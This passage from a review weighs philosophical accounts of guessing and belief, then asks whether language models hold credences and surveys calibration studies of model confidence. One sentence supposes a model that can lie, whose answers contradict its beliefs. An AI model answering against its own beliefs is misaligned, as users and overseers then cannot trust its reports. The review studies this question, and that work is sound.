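The result counts against the formula on its own, but clustering would lead to the same prediction. "Red or blue" can never beat "red or yellow" in this box. Dorst and Mandelkern measure how far a guess can stand out by the largest possible ratio of its value to that of its best rival. Naming one colour scores 1.67, naming three scores 1.12 and naming two scores only 1. The experiment therefore separates the two theories less than it first appears to. It also doesn't answer Clarke, whose doubt is about which outcomes people may name, not how many.

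Older experiments give the trade-off some indirect support. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda and asked whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of subjects chose the second description, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people were rating the two descriptions as guesses. If the possible answers are the four combinations of bank teller or not and feminist or not, "feminist bank teller" rules out three and "bank teller" rules out two. If a bank teller like Linda has a 0.8 chance of being a feminist, the longer description is the better guess whenever *J* is above 2.44.

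If this explanation is right, people should make the mistake more often when the added detail is more likely. Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi found this pattern in a 2012 experiment. They asked people to compare "Mark is a scientist" with "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery", and varied how many of the 100 lottery tickets Mark held. The more tickets he had, the more people ranked the longer statement as more probable. But these subjects were asked about probability, so the explanation works only if they answered a different question instead. If they did, people's reports of how probable something is may partly reflect how good an answer it would make, and not only their credence.

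### Thinking as guessing

Holguín argues that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. His evidence is what people can sensibly say. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. Alice holds 48, and 52 other people hold one each. It is reasonable to say "I think Alice will win", although she will probably lose. It is still reasonable if she holds ten tickets out of 1,000 and nobody else holds more than one, which gives her a 1 percent chance. Holguín concludes that no probability is so low that it always makes thinking something irrational.

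Whether you can think that an answer is true depends instead on how likely it is compared with its rivals. If three horses have chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent, you can think that the first will win. If you then learn that their chances are 45, 50 and 5 percent, you can no longer think so, even though you now consider the first horse more likely to win than before.

The comparison also depends on the question. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that James Bond is in London and a 20 percent chance for each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. You can say you think he is in London if asked which city he is in, but you should say Germany if asked which country. Holguín holds that people think things relative to a question, so the two answers don't contradict each other. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) raises a related problem. A rational inquirer's guess about where Latif will go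 should fit with her guess about whether he will go to Yale, but if she guesses the most likely answer each time, she can answer "Yale" to the first question and "no" to the second. The paper argues that a familiar appeal to context doesn't resolve this.

Holguín claims that what people think is often a choice. He imagines two people who give four horses chances of winning of 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent. One thinks the first horse will win, and the other has no view except that some horse will. They would accept the same bets, and neither would rely on the first horse's winning. Since their credences and almost all their behaviour are the same, Holguín infers that they differ in which answer they have chosen, much as someone calling a coin toss picks heads. The choice can be automatic and unconscious, and people don't have it about things they are sure of.

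If thinking is the same as believing, belief is often a choice as well. Holguín finds strong evidence that they are the same. It is hard to make sense of "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is", whereas "I think it's raining, but I'm not sure it is" is ordinary.

### How far this conflicts with Owens

Owens argues that people can choose to guess but cannot choose to believe. If beliefs are guesses and guesses are chosen, he is wrong about belief. But some of the conflict arises because "guess" and "believe" each have more than one meaning.

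A guess can be something a person says or a mental state. Dorst and Mandelkern imagine that someone threatens to punch you unless you correctly guess how many jellybeans are in a jar. You should name a number, perhaps 457, even if you have very little idea. The threat gives you a reason to say 457, but it needn't change what you think about the jar. Owens's contestant also guesses by giving an answer, which a prize can make worthwhile. Holguín identifies belief with the mental state. He reports that he can't make himself think that a god exists for the sake of a wager, though he leaves open whether other people could. So he and Owens might well agree that a £100 reward wouldn't enable the contestant to believe that B is right.

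The philosophers John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that "believe" in ordinary English names a weak state, close to considering something more likely than the alternatives. Clarke replies that "I believe" may often just soften a statement. Even if the word is weak, he argues, English has other ways to describe a stronger state. It makes sense to say that Tim thinks it's legal to turn right at a red light but isn't satisfied that it is, or that he has concluded that it's legal but isn't certain. There seems to be a state that people ordinarily recognise between thinking something likely and being certain of it, and Clarke takes this state to be what philosophers usually mean by belief.

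One might object that concluding something involves reasoning one's way to it as well as believing it. Clarke accepts that strong belief may be complex in this way, and claims only that it is an ordinary notion. That seems to be all Owens needs. With a credence of 0.38 you can say that you think Latif will go to Yale, but you can't just decide to be satisfied that he will. Holguín himself suggests that philosophers who reject his view may have been describing acceptance, or being sure. If so, Owens can be right about strong belief and Holguín about weak belief.

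A smaller disagreement remains over whether weak belief obeys the exclusivity principle that Owens's defenders rely on. Your evidence doesn't settle whether to think "Yale" or only "Yale or Harvard". If you choose "Yale" because it is more informative, your reason has no bearing on whether "Yale" is true, so weak belief breaks the principle even if money has no influence on it. Your credence that Latif will go to Yale should still be 0.38 whichever answer you choose.

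### What guesses reveal about credences

A credence of 0.38 is neither true nor false, so it is unclear what would make it accurate. In the forthcoming book *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) explains the accuracy of credences in terms of guesses, which can be true or false. This explanation requires some guesses to be more rational than others, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied in 1974, calling guessing "a substitute for proper reasoning". He also observed that people sometimes say they are guessing to signal that they don't stand behind their answer.

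Horowitz points out that people speak of good guesses and educated guesses, and that it is fair to criticise someone who picks the multiple-choice option that their evidence supports less. "Your guess is as good as mine" would be trivially true if no guess were better than another. She also imagines having to choose between the claim that the moon is made of green cheese and the claim that the next seven cars you see will all be green Toyotas. Both are almost certainly false, but choosing the Toyotas is clearly more sensible. Cohen may be right about signalling, but his conclusion does not follow, because someone can disclaim responsibility for an answer and still have chosen it well or badly. Horowitz allows readers who side with Cohen to treat her use of "guess" as a stipulation.

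She treats guesses as forced choices between two options, made only to answer truly, so informativeness plays no part. She takes no position on whether guesses are beliefs. In her terms, a person's credences license guessing whichever option has the higher credence, or either one if they are equal. Credences are more accurate the more they license true guesses rather than false ones. Only questions with one true option and one false option count, since no guess can be false when both are true.

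AUROC, a measure used for language models, is closely related to these forced choices. It is the share of guesses that would be correct if someone took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and picked the one with higher confidence, breaking ties at random.

Only the order of the credences matters in such choices, so credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in rain both license guessing "rain" over "no rain". This makes it harder to explain why 0.8 is more accurate than 0.6 when it is raining. Horowitz borrows a solution from Gabrielle Kerbel. Suppose Susan has a credence of 0.8 in rain and Matthew has 0.6, and each must choose between "it's raining" and "this coin will land heads", where the coin has a 0.7 chance of heads. Susan chooses rain and is right, while Matthew chooses heads and has a 0.3 chance of being wrong.

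Coins with other biases would separate other credences. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a person with credence *c* in rain guesses correctly with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)²/2 when it is raining, which is 0.98 for Susan and 0.92 for Matthew. When it is dry, the probability is (1 − *c*²)/2, which is 0.18 for Susan and 0.32 for Matthew. In both cases, the term that depends on *c* is half the Brier penalty, subtracted from a constant, so scoring a long enough series of all-or-nothing guesses can reward the same thing as a proper scoring rule for probabilities.

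The method works only if people match their credences to the known chances of the coins. Horowitz imagines a lucky Matthew who doesn't match them, but whose credence in every truth is higher than his credence in any falsehood. He would guess as an omniscient person would, even if he gave every truth a credence of 0.6 and every falsehood 0.5. Horowitz therefore defends a weaker claim, about a single credence considered apart from the person's other opinions. When someone guesses between a truth and a falsehood, a credence of 0.8 in the truth does at least as well as 0.6 whatever their credence in the falsehood, and it does better if that credence is, for example, 0.7.

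## Whether a language model can be said to have beliefs or credences

A credence applies to a proposition, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. After the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?", the probability of "David" is an estimate of how the text will continue. It can be low for reasons unrelated to Fincher, such as that the reply is likely to begin with "The film". Researchers therefore need a rule for converting token probabilities into a credence, and the obvious rules give different results.

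### Three credences for one film

Stated confidence, counts of sampled answers and token probabilities can differ for a single answer, as they did for Paris. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, treat them as three ways of assigning a credence and illustrate them with *Fight Club*. To get a token probability, they ask the model whether it is true that Fincher directed the film and take the probability of "True".

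Suppose a model writes "95%" when a researcher asks how confident it is that the answer is Fincher. Over 100 samples, it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. When asked whether Fincher is correct, it gives "True" a probability of 0.75. Its credence in Fincher is then 0.95, 0.40 or 0.75, depending on the method. With a one-point penalty for errors, the model should abstain if its credence is 0.40 but answer if it is 0.75 or 0.95.

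A model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so the same model might write 95 percent on one run and 80 percent on the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly indicate a credence. This variation doesn't seem to prevent the reports from measuring a credence, since bathroom scales that vary by a kilogram still measure weight, and people's reports of their confidence vary too. Averaging many reports would help if they cluster around the credence, but nobody has established that they do.

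Another problem with counting answers is that the user's settings affect the count. Many programs use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. With *p* at 0.3, the model above would name Fincher every time, and its credence would seem to rise from 0.40 to 1. Keeling and Street suggest setting both *p* and the temperature to 1, so that the draws follow the probabilities the model learned in training.

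Even then, they see no established reason why the frequencies should match a credence. In people, the two often differ. A quiz contestant who is 40 percent sure the answer is Fincher and 35 percent sure it is Coppola would sensibly say "Fincher" every time, so counting her answers would make her look certain.

### From "Yes" to a proposition

Suppose a researcher asks a language model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model gives a probability of 0.70 to "Yes", 0.05 to other ways of agreeing, such as "Sure", and 0.10 to "No" and its equivalents. It gives 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.03 to irrelevant words such as "triangle".

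Taking the probability of "Yes" alone as the credence gives 0.70, but there is no good reason to leave out "Sure". Adding the other ways of agreeing gives 0.75, but this still counts the probability of "triangle" as doubt about Fincher. Dividing the probability of agreement by the total probability of agreement and disagreement gives 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. Keeling and Street object that this ignores "Probably", which does express an attitude to the claim, and that there is no obvious way to combine a 0.12 probability of writing "Probably" with a 0.70 probability of writing "Yes".

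Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence by the rule that gives 0.88. They leave phrases such as "I am quite sure" out of the definition because such phrases ought to match the model's credence, and researchers can check whether they do only if credence is defined without them.

That is a good reason to leave out "Probably" as well, but Keeling and Street also object that the probabilities change with the wording. The probability for "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" may differ from 0.88, and preferring one wording would be arbitrary. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their definition fails for a model that can lie, because its answers could contradict its beliefs.

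### What researchers claim when they attribute credences

Keeling and Street claim that when researchers attribute credences to language models, they generally mean it literally. They also claim that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that present methods may fail to measure them even if they exist.

One argument for taking researchers literally when they attribute confidence to language models is that they describe models as confident about films and medicine as well as about which token comes next. Many also say they want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. This distinction would make little sense if the model had no confidence of its own to report.

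Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. A model's own reports are weak evidence for such a state, because developers train models to imitate people who have credences. The evidence would be stronger if credences best explained something models can do, such as moving around a simulated environment by text commands and then describing it. But the model might do this using statistical patterns in language instead of credences.

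Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street point out that they could do this even if the activity encoded desires rather than beliefs, as long as the things the model desired tended to be true.

### Standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make a model's internal state count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual tests of human belief work badly on models. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar if it rains, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

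**Accuracy.** The state should mark true claims as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. This rules out states that couldn't help explain the model's successes. But the test claims have to be well established, so a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might pass just as well as one that tracked the truth.

**Coherence.** To count as a belief or credence, a model's internal state should respect logic and probability. For example, it should represent "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as equally likely to be true. This rules out states that depend on wording. Earlier researchers took one such state for belief, but it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to the test. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but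 credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough to identify a belief, because a consistent fiction is also coherent.

**Uniformity** requires a model to mark truth with the same internal code across subjects, such as claims about cities and claims about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic because a model with separate codes for different subjects might still track the truth in some sense, but researchers could not read its beliefs on a new subject.

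**Use.** The state should guide what the model writes, as a belief would. This rules out information that the model only stores, as a dictionary does. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, altering the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should make its advice worse.

Herrmann and Levinstein think that none of the four standards is enough alone, and that models may have no state that meets them all. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider such internal methods too fragile and would start from behaviour, as people did when they attributed beliefs to each other long before brain scans existed.

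Some sceptics doubt that language models have beliefs at all. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns against casually describing models with words such as "believes". He argues that a bare model doesn't really know anything because it fundamentally only predicts sequences, whereas a believer ordinarily interacts with the world and can check beliefs against it. He allows that the word becomes more suitable when developers connect a model to tools, images or a robot, so his caution applies less to many current systems than to bare models.

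Herrmann and Levinstein reply that he confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake the redescription fallacy and add that post-training optimises models for more than prediction.

This removes an argument against beliefs in language models but does not supply one for them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein offer one. They argue that models meet five conditions drawn from philosophical theories of representation, including that internal states carry information about the world and cause the system's behaviour. But they hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these suggestive but not decisive.

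### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Norms of rationality apply to a person, who can be at fault for contradicting herself, but not to a toaster, which therefore can't be irrational. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether these norms apply to a language model. Their answer depends on the model's training and relies on the idea that a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a base model's internal states aren't beliefs, because their function is to predict text, and a false picture of the world wouldn't be defective if it predicted the text better. A base model need not be consistent either, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions. Post-training can reward truthful answers and so give the states a new function, which makes falsehood a defect. The model then ought to avoid contradictory beliefs, because they cannot all be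 true.

A similar argument applies to credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed the film and 0.5 that he didn't. The squared errors add up to 0.34 if he did and 0.74 if he didn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give lower totals in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower error whatever the truth turns out to be. A system that aims at accuracy therefore ought to be coherent.

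It is less clear that post-training gives a model this aim. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they believe to be true. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise. A model's contradictions are also hard to interpret, since they may show that it is failing to be rational or that it has faithfully learned contradictory text.

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that norms for updating on evidence don't yet apply to language models, because models cannot perceive the world. On this view, a model that ignored a biopsy report would be a bad diagnostic tool but not irrational. This argument is less convincing, because they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a document in a prompt looks much like testimony.

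### Behaving as if it believed

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed ways to avoid much of this dispute. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal, whether or not it has a mind. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivist philosophers treat this definition as a theory of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief".

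Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, although it seems to be a different kind of thing from a modern language model. He is right that the term "quasi-desire" doesn't capture such a difference, but Chalmers did not design it to. The term is more informative when someone also measures how well interpreting a system this way predicts its behaviour.

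Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested 500 cases in each of three areas. In one area, the model had to judge whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and in another, whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For each case, they made 16 requests, including some for probabilities, bets and decisions. They inferred a single number from some of the replies, as a candidate for the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other replies.

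For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of replies correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Allowing two numbers per case did not detectably improve them. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other replies. Weaker models were much less consistent.

This partly answers Keeling and Street's worry, because in strong models the stated probability and the decisions seem to reflect the same quantity. That quantity may still be badly calibrated, since a model can be consistently wrong. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

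It is also unclear what would hold the belief. Chalmers assigns quasi-beliefs to something tied to a single conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, consider the characters that models simulate, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch regards as projections by the user. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The confidence a researcher obtains in a new conversation may therefore differ from the confidence behind an earlier answer.

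The philosopher Keith Frankish interprets models as playing a "chat game", in which each reply is a move that should suit the conversation. A true answer may often be the best move, but on this view "Fincher" would still not be a guess in Owens's sense, because a guesser has to aim at the truth rather than at a suitable reply.

### What measurements can establish either way

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions. If so, a model that writes "95%" has not reported anything. But researchers can still test whether the answers it marks "95%" are right 95 percent of the time, and if they are, a user can rely on the number as an indicator of accuracy.

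Experiments that change the evidence or the payoffs don't depend on settling whether models have beliefs. If a model's stated confidence in the answer "Fincher" falls from 95 to 60 percent when researchers raise only the penalty for errors, the number isn't behaving as a credence should. It is harder to tell whether an underlying credence changed or only the report of it. To find out, researchers would also have to compare the model's sampled answers, token probabilities and decisions before and after the change.

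## Calibration studies of sampled answers and stated confidence

Researchers can compare a model's confidence with the share of its answers that are right, whether or not the model has credences. They have done this for the distribution of answers a model gives when sampled many times on the same question, and for the confidence it states. Base models' answer distributions are surprisingly well calibrated, although nobody trained the models for this. Stated confidence is usually too high, by an amount that varies greatly between models.

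### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Developers train a base model to minimise its log loss at each token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the next word in some kind of context is "Paris" 60 percent of the time, with all other words treated as a single alternative. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.696, while one that gives it 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes token probabilities towards the real frequencies.

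Confidence in whole answers can be badly calibrated even when token probabilities are well calibrated, because errors that cancel out across tokens may not cancel out when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose a model always gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.8. On half of the questions that token is always right, and on the other half it is right 60 percent of the time, so the token probabilities are perfectly calibrated overall. The model's confidence in a ten-token answer is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. But about 50 percent of the answers are right, because the whole answer is always right on the first half of the questions and almost never right on the second.

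If this model could distinguish the two kinds of question, it could lower its loss by giving probabilities of 1 and 0.6 instead of 0.8 for both. Nakkiran and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why a base model might be calibrated over the meanings of its answers. Suppose that when 70 percent of a model's samples share a meaning, that meaning is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could then lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely in such cases. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that training has already made all the improvements that are easy to learn, which is plausible but unproven.

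Some adjustments are hard to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely as its eventual answer, it has to change the probabilities of its opening words, such as "It's" or "The capital". This requires some estimate, before it writes anything, of how often it will answer Paris, but no information about whether Paris is right.

The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after post-training that replaces log loss with another objective, or when a model reasons step by step and cannot predict its answer beforehand.

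### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the researchers drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers that had the most common meaning, then checked whether that meaning was right.

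Across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. It made little difference whether they answered in a phrase or a full sentence. Size didn't matter much either, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

Base models were underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up well below 100 percent of the sampled answers. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer at once, so the maths itself wasn't the cause.

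To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 models to predict the model's answer distribution from the question alone. Calibration error was generally low where the add-on predicted well, and it was high where the add-on predicted badly, as with step-by-step reasoning. This matches the theory's prediction, although the test covered only fifteen cases, all on GSM8K.

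Good calibration also depends on the questions resembling the training text. A base model learns how often people write something, and people often write falsehoods. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore think calibration may be poor on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. However, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had earlier found, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), that large models were well calibrated on it when shown lettered answer options. Choosing among visible options is easier than producing an answer, because the options show the model which alternatives to consider.

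### What post-training changes

Kadavath and colleagues studied base models at Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and including examples in the prompt improved their calibration. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse because the models chose "none of the above" too rarely.

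They also looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. These models seemed very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. Changing the temperature doesn't change which options the model rates as more likely, so RLHF seemed mainly to have exaggerated the differences between their probabilities.

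Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the same harm to calibration. GPT-4's accuracy did not fall, with an average score on multiple-choice exams of 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent afterwards. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

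In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) later separated the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format, which uses markers to show which text comes from the user and which from the model. They compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and used the probability of each answer letter as the confidence. The average calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models with the same plain prompt, and 0.22 for the post-trained models with the chat format. Accuracy rose from 68 to 73 percent across these three conditions.

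The increase in error varied widely between models. Error rose from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B. In all three families, it rose less for the larger model.

Calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. A version trained further on example replies, also with log loss, stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version that developers had then trained to favour preferred replies over rejected ones did not. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers also makes models overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) improved calibration by adding a Brier score to the reward.

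### A calibrated sampler is a poor guesser

Losing calibration in this way can make a model better at answering. Take four possible answers with probabilities of 38, 30, 20 and 12 percent, as in the law-school case, and suppose that these are also the chances that each answer is right. A model that samples from these probabilities gives the first answer 38 percent of the time and is right on 38 percent of those occasions. Doing the same for every answer gives

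0.38² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.12² = 0.289.

The sampler is therefore right about 29 percent of the time, whereas a model that always gave the first answer would be right 38 percent of the time.

The difference is smaller when one answer is nearly certain. With probabilities of 95 and 5 percent, sampling is right 90.5 percent of the time, while always giving the most likely answer is right 95 percent of the time. If all the answers are equally likely, the two strategies do equally well.

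Log loss rewards a model for matching the full probability distribution, while a reward for correct answers is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer. In the four-answer case, a model that did this would put 100 percent on an answer that is right 38 percent of the time. Its answer distribution would be badly calibrated, but its guesses would be right as often as possible. Someone who wanted to answer correctly would always give the most likely answer, so in this respect the sampled answers of a well-calibrated base model don't behave like sensible guesses.

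Users can make a sampler behave more like a guesser. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely next token, although this doesn't always produce the most likely meaning. Another method is to draw several answers and keep the most common one, which can't help when that answer is wrong. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) tried this in *DirEAG* with five samples per problem on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 76 percent with a single answer to 93 percent with voting. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose only from 53 to 54 percent, and on another set of maths problems it fell from 67 to 59 percent.

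### Ways of asking for confidence

If a model always gives the answer it rates most likely, repeated sampling can't reveal its uncertainty, so researchers ask it how confident it is. The simplest method is to request a number along with the answer. *ConfidenceBench*, for example, requires models to choose one of four options and give a probability from 0 to 100.

Researchers can also ask for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, which should make the model consider alternatives. When Xu and colleagues asked for five, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but its accuracy fell from 76 to 59 percent. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 53 to 7 percent. The prompting method can therefore change the answers as well as the confidence, which makes it hard to compare methods fairly.

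For verbal classes, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them into evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The wording of the prompt can cause problems with verbal classes too. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven small models a prompt with ten classes, and five of them answered fewer than 5 percent of the trivia questions correctly. Models whose accuracy collapsed in this way had answered 59 to 76 percent correctly with a numeric prompt. The ten-class prompt told models to classify "the answer above" without any explanation, and some may have skipped the answer.

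The answer format can also affect how much doubt a model expresses. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it could answer in words, 27 percent when it could abstain, and 80 percent when it had to give a number.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer by asking the model about it afterwards, in a separate pass. The best-known version of this method is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and took the probability of "(A)" as the confidence. P(True) is a token probability, but researchers have to ask the model about the answer to get it.

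P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own sampled answer being true, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent when the prompt contained no worked examples. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. It also improved on short questions when the prompt included five of the model's own samples. For example, if those samples name Thomas Jefferson and John Adams as the third US president, that is a reason to lower P(True) for James Monroe.

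Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had more difficulty judging answers from larger models than from smaller ones, and suspected that models might be overconfident about their own samples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. Average confidence was higher for the model's own reply with every method, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for confidence stated as a percentage and 27 for confidence stated in verbal classes. Since the question and answer didn't change, the extra confidence has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

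### Overconfidence and crowding near the top

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise two early studies of stated confidence. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence tended to be too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express confidence. Both findings can be true, since stated confidence could be too high and still be better calibrated than token probabilities. They conflict if one takes the first to show that asking a model for its confidence solves the calibration problem.

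Later studies confirm the overconfidence and show that many models use only a small part of the confidence scale. In Cacioli's study of seven small models, an average of 92 percent of stated confidences were 95 or higher. Two models answered more than 500 questions without giving a confidence below 50.

Stated confidence also crowds near the top of the scale in larger models. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) analysed confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The median model stated 90 or more on 91 percent of the questions, but AUROC still averaged 0.70 because small differences near the top of the scale carried some information. If a model writes 98 more often when it is right and 92 more often when it is wrong, its confidence can rank answers usefully even though all the values are high.

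A user who discards answers with a stated confidence below 50 will usually keep almost all of them, including the errors. A cut-off between 90 and 95 separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance for most of the 33 models, but that is a low standard, and a few models did not meet it. Gemma 3 1B stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96 percent of the questions, and its AUROC was 0.50.

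*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is weak evidence of how models compare with humans. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from random picks. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

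Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale and was, if anything, underconfident in all four categories of question. Language models often state confidence near the top of the scale, but this result shows that not all of them do.

More recent models also differ greatly in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 such answers in the standard condition, with an average confidence of 98.5 percent, and 83 percent of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97, with an average confidence of 94.5 percent, and 95 percent were right, so it was close to perfectly calibrated in this range. These figures cover only high-confidence answers, so they don't show how well either model identified its doubtful ones.

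### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which in some cases helps them notice weak answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at the high setting. More reasoning thus seemed to help only up to the standard setting. Brier scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so these figures alone don't show that GPT-5's confidence became better calibrated.

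Small reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses to each maths problem from three such models. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and high confidence was common among the wrong answers too.

The one reasoning model among the seven small models in Cacioli's trivia study tended to state lower confidence after longer reasoning. The correlation was −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty. Longer reasoning may have lowered the model's confidence directly. Alternatively, some questions may have been especially hard for this model without being hard in general, which would lead to both longer reasoning and lower confidence.

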